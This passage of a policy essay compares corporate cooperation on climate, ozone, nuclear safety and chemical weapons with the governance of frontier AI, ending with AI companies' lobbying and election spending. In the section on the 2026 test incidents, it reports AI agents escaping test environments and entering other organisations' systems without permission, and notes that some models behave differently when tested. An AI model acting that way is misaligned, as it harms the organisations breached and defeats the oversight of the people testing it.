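They then matched these gains and losses to each company's lobbying expenses. Companies with more at stake spent more, and the two sides spent similar amounts. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers and General Electric among the expected winners. But a dollar spent by an expected loser seemed to change the bill's chances more than a dollar spent by an expected winner. Meng and Rode included this difference in a model of lobbying as a contest and estimated that all the lobbying together cut the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% (Fernandez, 2019, *Climate Undermined by Lobbying*). An earlier estimate valued the climate damage the bill would have prevented at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop represents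 an expected loss of about $60 billion.

The result assumes that bets reflected what investors in general believed, although few people traded in this market. *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014), an earlier paper on the same bill, addressed this problem by focusing on days with heavy trading and major political news, and concluded that any remaining error was probably small. The result also assumes that investors were reacting to this bill and not to some other climate policy that might replace it.

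The most fragile assumption is that opponents lobbied more effectively. Meng's 2014 paper found that winners and losers got equal returns from lobbying. If that were true, two sides spending similar amounts would have roughly cancelled each other out. Meng and Rode could not say why their later paper found higher returns for the losers, though they suggested that opponents might organise better or know more about the bill's effects. In a related paper, Rode puts the reduction at up to 12 points and the cost at $45 billion.

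Even if the estimate is right, lobbying was only one of several causes of the bill's failure, since the bill would have had only slightly better than even odds without it. Meng also mentions President Obama's decision to put health care first, the rise of the Tea Party movement, and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority. Meng and Rode calculated that giving more free permits to the companies that stood to lose most would have weakened the opposition and raised the bill's chances.

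### Do voluntary programmes cut emissions?

Governments that could not pass binding limits often asked companies to cut emissions voluntarily. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran the Climate Wise programme from 1993 to 2000, in which more than 600 industrial firms pledged to reduce their emissions and received technical advice and public recognition. The Energy Department kept the 1605(b) register, where companies could report their cuts. By 2004, companies were reporting direct reductions of 277 million tonnes a year.

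Such totals do not show what a programme achieved. If half the factories in an industry were about to replace their old boilers and so cut their energy use by 10%, their managers might join the programme because they could promise a cut at no extra cost. Members would then do 10 points better than non-members even if the programme had no effect. Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is, because growing companies are more likely to join and their energy use tends to rise.

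*Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) used confidential census data on individual factories to try to remove this bias. The researchers estimated how likely each factory was to join, given its size, growth, energy costs, industry and region. They then paired each member with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how their energy bills changed over the next three years.

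They concluded that neither programme changed spending on fuel or electricity by more than 10%, and the effect was probably below 5%. Companies on the Energy Department's register spent slightly less on electricity than similar companies. Climate Wise members spent slightly more for a couple of years, but this may only be because the companies they were compared with were growing more slowly. Energy bills are also an imperfect measure, since a chemical plant could have cut other greenhouse gases without using less energy. Still, the estimated effects are far smaller than those the two agencies claimed.

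Companies in voluntary programmes have sometimes done better when they expected a law. Morgenstern and colleagues describe the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of toxic chemicals while they faced the threat of regulation. Two studies found that members cut their releases by more than they otherwise would have. A third found that this result reversed in the chemical industry when it excluded two substances that the law was already phasing out, so part of the apparent voluntary progress was legal compliance.

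### The net-zero alliances

The largest recent attempt at cooperation came from finance. In 2021 a group of banks launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations. Members promised to set interim targets within 18 months of joining and to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, the point at which as much greenhouse gas is removed from the air as is still emitted. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

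*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's loan records to test whether joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance changed how banks lent. An earlier version found that members cut lending to the polluting industries they had targeted, but so did comparable banks outside the alliance. The later version found no sign that members withdrew from those industries faster than other banks, and it ruled out a difference of more than 2.6%. Members did not charge polluters more or finance more renewable power, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. The banks did receive better ratings for environmental and social responsibility after they joined.

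The alliance had no strong means of enforcement. A bank that failed to report its progress could lose its membership, but outsiders could not easily verify what it had done to change its borrowers' behaviour. Promises to act by 2050 may also affect lending too late for the study to observe.

Republican officials in American states nevertheless treated the alliances as a threat to competition. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their alliance membership. In May 2023, 23 attorneys general wrote to members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which eight large European insurers and reinsurers had founded in 2021. They suggested that the insurers' joint targets might break antitrust law and were raising prices for consumers. Munich Re had already left in March because of antitrust risk, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left within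 weeks of the letter. That summer the alliance stopped requiring members to set targets, and it closed in April 2024.

Six American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and Canadian banks soon followed. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits. The alliance loosened its rules to keep the remaining members, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in summer 2025. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that the members voted to close it on 3 October 2025. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock left and has since dropped the requirement to aim for net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership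 Goals* (2025).

The timing suggests that the antitrust threat mattered more for the insurers than for the banks. Insurers left in a rush right after a legal letter, with no change of government to explain it, and American states have particular power over them because states regulate insurance. The banks had been under investigation for two years before they left, so the election probably influenced them more. Antitrust law also gave them a respectable reason to drop a promise that had become politically awkward.

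No court ruled either alliance illegal. The threat of a long and expensive case was enough, which is a bad sign for cooperation among AI companies. Member banks chose their own targets and could still lend to anyone, whereas an agreement to slow AI development would restrict competition more directly. *Buist* shows that customers will sue over much less than a signed agreement.

### Technology companies and their own pledges

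Four of the companies now building AI data centres made ambitious climate promises before the AI boom. Google and Meta aim to reach net zero by 2030 and Amazon by 2040. Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits.

| Company | Pledge | Reported emissions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | 51% above 2019 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 23% above 2020 |
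| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 33% above 2019 |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | Well above 2020 |

These figures predate most of the construction. The four companies' capital spending has roughly tripled since 2024. None has missed its final deadline yet, but Google, Meta and Microsoft have only about four years left and were moving away from their targets.

The pledges had some effect. The four companies are among the world's largest corporate buyers of clean electricity, and in 2024 Google reduced the emissions from powering its data centres by 12% while using 27% more electricity. Much of the increase in the companies' emissions came from suppliers that make the chips, steel and concrete. The companies kept trying to build more cleanly but did not cut back on building. If they treat safety promises the same way, they will pay for safeguards that fit their schedules and resist any that would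 make them fall behind.

### Where companies and markets helped

Companies have been divided over climate policy. In 2007 General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and several other large companies joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership, which campaigned for a national limit on emissions. Its proposals shaped the Waxman-Markey bill. In 2015 six European oil and gas companies, including Shell and BP, asked governments for a price on carbon.

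Some corporate support for climate regulation was self-interested. General Electric made wind turbines, and European oil companies also sell natural gas, which a carbon price favours over coal. Some of the support may have been insincere. In 2021 undercover Greenpeace activists filmed an Exxon lobbyist saying that the company backed a carbon tax partly because it would never happen. Exxon's chief executive replied that the remarks did not represent the company's position. But self-interested support can still help a bill pass Congress, and it shows that an industry can split over regulation if some firms expect to gain from it.

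Emissions have also fallen in some countries without much cooperation among companies. The price of solar panels dropped by about 90% in the 2010s. Britain got around 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. American emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, a larger cut than the Waxman-Markey bill would have required by then. The pandemic accounted for part of that fall, and cheap natural gas for much of the rest.

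Companies made these changes because cleaner power had become the cheaper choice. Governments had done much to make it cheaper by subsidizing early solar power in Germany and China and taxing coal power in Britain. Once prices fell, competition spread the technology faster than any pledge had, though global emissions still reached a record in 2024. The equivalent in AI would be a safety method that also made models more useful, such as training that stops them from ignoring instructions, which customers would pay for. It is harder to imagine a technology that would make it profitable for AI companies to wait.

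### How far climate change resembles AI

Limiting climate change depends on the combined efforts of millions of contributors, whereas a few firms control frontier AI, and some of its risks depend on whichever actor does the least to prevent them. The table sets out the main differences.

| Difference | Climate change | Frontier AI | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Millions of emitters | A handful of leading firms | Easier |
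| Companies' view of the danger | Many denied it or played it down | Several leaders warn of it | Easier |
| What restraint requires | Replacing most of the energy system | Delaying or limiting new models | Easier |
| How efforts combine | Every tonne avoided helps | One careless firm may cause a disaster | Harder |
| Measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | No agreed unit of risk | Harder |
| Reward for defecting | Lower costs | Possibly a lasting lead | Harder |
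| Time available | Decades | Perhaps a few years | Harder |

The small number of firms is the best reason not to assume that AI companies will repeat the climate record. Olson expected little from a group of millions, so its failure is weak evidence about a group of five or six whose leaders know one another. A delay of a few months would also cost society much less than giving up coal did in the 1990s. In Just Security, Chesterman cites David Collingridge's observation that a new technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and that control is slow and costly once the harms are clear. Fossil fuels had powered the economy for more than a century before governments tried to limit them. Businesses are adopting AI quickly, but they could keep using this year's models for longer than they could go without electricity.

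A single careless firm undermines cooperation more when each firm's risk is high. Suppose five firms each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If four of them become completely safe, it falls to 10%, so partial cooperation removes about three quarters of the danger, much as it would with emissions. If each firm's chance were 90%, making four of them safe would only reduce the total from nearly 100% to 90%. People who think advanced AI is very likely to go wrong therefore have more reason to insist that every firm take part.

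Even in the milder case, the fifth firm could attract the others' customers and investors, move faster and become more dangerous. Climate policy has a similar problem when factories move to countries with weaker rules, but moving does not give a factory a technological lead that nobody can close.

The most practical difference between climate and AI governance may be measurement. A government can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, so it can tax them or sell permits. Nobody can yet quantify the risk a new AI model adds.

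Many of the largest oil and coal producers, including Saudi Aramco and Coal India, belong mainly to governments, and they have been no quicker than private companies to cut production. Public ownership gave those governments the authority to limit production, but they depended on the revenue as much as any shareholder would.

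## Industries where firms did cooperate

Companies have handled some shared problems much better than climate change. Chemical makers stopped producing the gases that damage the ozone layer, American nuclear utilities learned to police one another, and chemical companies opened their factories to weapons inspectors. These cases are the best evidence against the premise that companies seldom solve shared problems by themselves, but governments were closely involved in all three. In a fourth case, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies mostly supervised themselves, and the results were worse.

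### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. It then led the industry's opposition to further limits, according to Smith (1998).

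*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's later change of position on CFCs largely to its commercial interests. American restrictions on spray cans had left CFC factories with too few customers, and the business made little money. DuPont had found possible substitutes in the 1970s but stopped paying for the research in the early 1980s, because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still available. In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's own scientists concluded that rising CFC production would do significant damage, and its environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. In September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

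DuPont's CFC business was weak, and the company stood to earn more if governments limited CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill and money to make them. Customers could afford the higher price. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, for example, a substitute at ten times the price adds only $18, or 3%, to the cost. But no company could have charged that much while rivals still sold CFCs, so the substitutes were a profitable alternative only because governments were about to restrict CFCs.

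The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by about 2000. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused to stop making CFCs, arguing that the science did not justify doing so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company called for a total phase-out three weeks later, after an international team reported that ozone over parts of the United States and Europe had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969. Falkner (2005) stresses that the 1987 agreement solved only part of the problem and that later revisions achieved much of the progress. The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

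The treaty also had to discourage countries from staying out and selling cheap CFCs to everyone else. It therefore restricted members' trade with non-members in the chemicals and in some products that contained them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that the economist Scott Barrett thinks climate negotiators should learn from these limits on free riding. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a treaty has to make countries join as well as comply, and that a trade restriction might do both.

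Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $1 million in lost trade for every country that has joined. Joining becomes cheaper than staying out once more than ten countries have joined, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. The trade ban thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The Protocol also took effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of CFC consumption had ratified it, so the first countries to sign did not risk acting alone.

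AI companies could copy that last feature, if antitrust law allowed it, by pledging to slow down only once every leading developer has signed the pledge. The trade ban would be harder to copy, because customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators but not a download. Barrett also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

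In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but it damaged public trust in every American reactor. The utilities that owned the reactors had largely kept to themselves before the accident, but nine months after it they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees treats INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' realisation that one careless company could ruin them all.

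After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked for lessons for the oil industry and described how INPO worked. A team of about 20 people, many from other utilities, inspected each site every two years, spending two weeks there and three or four more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

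The utilities' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charges lower premiums to plants with better INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and no utility has tried.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, worked only after the federal regulator acted. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, where some employees slept on the job. The owner did too little to fix these problems, and in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close plants, ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

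The oil spill commission concluded that INPO appeared to have made nuclear power safer. Plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. According to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a typical plant can now produce more than 93% of its maximum output over time. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and utilities had a financial reason to keep their plants running, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

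Shared blame gave the utilities a reason to hide problems as well as fix them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor. When the case began to expose poor practices at both companies, other plant owners pressed them to settle out of court.

Unlike AI companies, most of the utilities were also local monopolies in 1979, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. INPO survived when some states introduced competition, but by then it had been running for well over a decade.

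The oil spill commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, although it expected trouble from antitrust law, trade secrets and the industry's greater variety. It insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

### Responsible Care

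In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 practices covering pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

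*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. The study used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

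Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster afterwards. Members improved more slowly in some estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members' reductions, like those in the voluntary climate programmes, did not show that the programme worked.

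King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to benefit from the programme's good reputation. Because outsiders could not easily tell who was following the rules, membership made careless companies look careful. A trade association can also protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion of the industry without making it cleaner.

The study covered toxic emissions, but the economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. Both results make sense if companies care most about protecting the whole industry's reputation, since an explosion is more likely to make the news than a few extra tonnes of solvent. By 2002 the association had replaced the original codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

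AI companies' safety frameworks look more like the original Responsible Care than like INPO, because each company writes its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Some ingredients of these weapons also have ordinary uses. For example, thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint pen ink but can be turned into mustard gas. Inspectors therefore need to visit private factories that have never made a weapon. In a normal year they visit about 240 industrial sites.

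Chemical companies had good reason to resist inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, since an inspector might learn a valuable manufacturing secret. But they also needed to repair their image, because West German firms had helped Iraq and Libya build weapons plants in the 1980s, which embarrassed the industry in other countries too. The American trade association advised the negotiators, and companies let officials rehearse inspections at their plants. The final rules let a factory's managers cover sensitive equipment and documents if they show in another way that they are not making weapons.

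The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined it. American companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997.

Companies gave up very little under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because hardly any of them sold chemical weapons. An AI company might similarly accept inspections of its safeguards against helping terrorists make a biological weapon, since few paying customers want that help. Persuading the company to accept a limit on its main product would be much harder. The Convention shows that private firms can tolerate intrusive inspection, but it is weak evidence that they would agree to slow down.

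### Five conditions for cooperation

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on five conditions that seem to have helped.

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | A few dozen | No | No | Yes, but many followers |
| Shared blame for an accident | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Growing |
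| A check with penalties | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Checks, but few penalties |
| A regulator ready to step in | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Weak |
| A profitable alternative | Yes | Yes, since reliable plants earn more | Partly | Yes | For some safeguards, not for delay |

Four cases cannot settle which conditions matter most, especially since people remember three of them because they worked. But thousands of chemical companies accepted weapons inspections, so cooperation does not require a small number of firms. Responsible Care differs most clearly from the other cases in that it had no outside check backed by a penalty. King and Lenox point to the same difference when they compare it with INPO.

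AI companies have begun to admit outsiders, but on a much smaller scale than the nuclear utilities did. The utilities' safety organisation, INPO, has about 375 staff and an annual budget of around $110 million for its 22 members. METR, which evaluates AI models, has six people inside Anthropic. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' safety organisation, is still very far from becoming another INPO. Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. Each would then have a financial reason to watch the others, and the insurer could raise a careless company's premiums.

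The lack of a comparable regulator is a more serious weakness in the analogy between AI and nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) lists a permanent threat of government action among the reasons that nuclear self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and fragile public trust. No American agency has a routine power to stop the use of an AI model the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. A company that ignored an AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would risk embarrassment but could probably stay in business.

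DuPont's experience suggests that governments can sometimes create a profitable alternative. If a law required developers to prove that a model would stay within its authorised tasks, the companies best at proving it would gain customers from the others. Those companies would then have a commercial reason to support a strict law, just as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, but their rivals would have a reason to suspect their motives.

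### The test incidents of 2026

Shared blame is the condition that changed most in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino notes that Meta also disclosed a test incident, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Within a few months, four leading developers had admitted to similar failures, so none could easily blame the problem on a rival's carelessness.

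Amodei reasoned much as the nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island, writing that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. The companies also responded quickly. By the end of September, all four developers had signed the White House accord, which promised joint standards. INPO took nine months to create, but it began with much stronger powers.

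It is less clear that the incidents hurt the AI companies' business. After Three Mile Island, utilities cancelled orders for dozens of reactors, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. AI companies, by contrast, kept attracting customers and investment after the summer of 2026, so they mainly had to fear how a worse incident might affect public opinion and the law.

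Customers can also tell AI products apart better than a household can judge the reactor that supplies its electricity. Trout points out that users can see everyday faults, such as invented facts, fairly easily. A company therefore keeps much of the reward for being more reliable than its rivals, and companies share a reputation mainly with respect to rare disasters. Each company has the most to gain from leaving the prevention of such disasters to others.

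The experience of Responsible Care also suggests that companies whose main aim is to protect their shared reputation may stop at a cheaper, partial fix. An AI company can prevent a repeat of the 2026 headlines by cutting its test computers off from the internet. That is worth doing, but it would not change a model's tendency to break into systems, which could cause more harm once the model was in use.

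### Slow change and survivable accidents

Time is the strongest reason to doubt that AI companies can follow these examples. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs 14 years after the first warning about them. Some utilities challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and INPO did not fully establish that authority until the Peach Bottom case in 1988. Responsible Care went more than ten years before requiring much outside verification. AI companies may have only a few years before their models become far more dangerous.

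These industries could also learn from their disasters because most of society survived them unharmed. Three Mile Island caused no deaths that researchers could detect, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Bhopal was a catastrophe for one city, but governments and companies elsewhere could still change chemical production. An accident with a very capable AI system might do too much damage for society to recover and learn from it.

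This danger would remain even if every firm had good intentions. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose ten developers all want to avoid a disaster, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them releases such a model. A joint review before release could catch many of these errors.

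Unlike the utilities of 1979, AI companies can copy institutions that already exist, and Trout sees no reason for them to wait for a disaster before doing so. INPO also collects reports of minor faults and shares the lessons without naming the plant, so utilities can learn from a broken valve before it contributes to a meltdown. AI companies could treat the 2026 incidents the same way.

That method works only if small failures give warning of large ones. Unlike a valve under inspection, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 left evidence that people could find, but a more capable model might not.

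## How firms shape the rules meant to bind them

Nuclear utilities policed one another partly because a federal regulator could shut their plants. AI companies might do the same if they faced such a regulator, but they can influence whether they will. The argument's sixth premise is that firms can weaken the rules that would solve their shared problem. Published letters show that an AI company softened at least one important bill. In most other cases, people infer the companies' influence from their spending or from the timing of a change. The companies also lost some of their biggest political fights in 2025 and 2026, sometimes while working against one another.

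### Why a few firms have an advantage

Olson's reasoning about tariffs also applies to AI safety rules, because a few rich companies would bear most of the cost. If a rule would cost one company $800 million, lowering the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $8 million to that company, more than twice what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

Legislators depend on AI companies for jobs, tax revenue and technical advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated firms instead of the public, is more likely when a technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack knowledge ask experts, many of whom work for the companies.

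A company's spending is a poor guide to its influence, because even a small change in a bill's chances can be worth a lot to the company. It may spend heavily and still be losing, or spend little because it persuades officials easily.

### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report every quarter how much they spend lobbying the federal government. They list the topics, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each or which side they took. The totals below therefore include lobbying on subjects such as taxes and privacy.

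| Company | A quarter of 2025 | A quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million (July–September) | $5.9 million (July–September) |
| Google | $3.6 million (July–September) | About $3.3 million (average for January–June) |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million (July–September) | About $2.5 million (average for January–June) |
| Anthropic | $0.9 million (April–June) | $2.0 million (April–June) |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million (April–June) | $1.25 million (April–June) |
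| OpenAI | About $0.6 million (April–June) | $1.2 million (April–June) |

The 2025 figures come mainly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). For 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* summarises Financial Times figures for Google and Microsoft, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the other three.

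The older technology companies spend the most on lobbying, but their budgets have changed little, while the companies that depend most on AI have roughly doubled theirs. Anthropic spent only $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), though that total covers many more clients than the six in the table. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

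Estimates of the same companies' lobbying spending can also differ. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, up 61% from a year earlier and 23% from the previous quarter. The 23% increase implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

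The growth in spending shows that the companies think Washington's decisions matter more than before, but not that they are getting the decisions they want. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and about half aim to reduce its harms, so the companies may be spending more because they have more to fear.

Not all lobbying money is spent against regulation. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and has publicly asked for stricter rules on both. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI security, was therefore wrong about Anthropic when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

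### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies' executives and investors spent far more on elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

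A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated group, Public First Action, which the article calls a super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the group as a nonprofit and notes that Anthropic barred it from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since the group can use Anthropic's money for other work and save its unrestricted donations for campaigns.

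The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of campaign records puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Either total is several times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

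Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The race may still have deterred other legislators, because the super PACs also aim to punish those who push for state AI rules, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. A legislator who watched the race might decide not to write an AI bill, and that effect would be hard to observe because there would be no bill to point to.

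The networks became more cautious after the primaries. According to Sledge, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

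A super PAC can report a high success rate even after a bad election by backing favourites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network that AI's super PACs copied. Fairshake backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

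The defeats count against the idea that AI companies can buy a friendly Congress. They don't prove that AI money harmed the candidates who received it, since many of the Republicans might have lost anyway in an election that, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gave Democrats control of Congress. Fear of the super PACs hasn't silenced members of the new Congress either. Londoño (2026), who opposes strict rules, writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members have shown an appetite for them, although any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

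### Information and staff

Companies can also influence rules by shaping what officials know. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), the main study of capture in American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. They define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good law that companies lobbied for doesn't count.

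Wei and colleagues identified 15 ways companies can influence policy. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of the 17 interviews), in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards that everyone else starts from. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and the selective release of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned companies' high status among officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

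Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. In the economist George Stigler's classic theory, by contrast, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believed in 2024, before the super PACs existed, but not of how often each method worked. The study did not list industry staff among the experts.

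California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is an example of firms setting the regulatory agenda. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice most of them had already developed themselves. Whether this is regulatory capture depends on what legislators would have written without that precedent. They may have chosen the requirement because they knew the companies could meet it.

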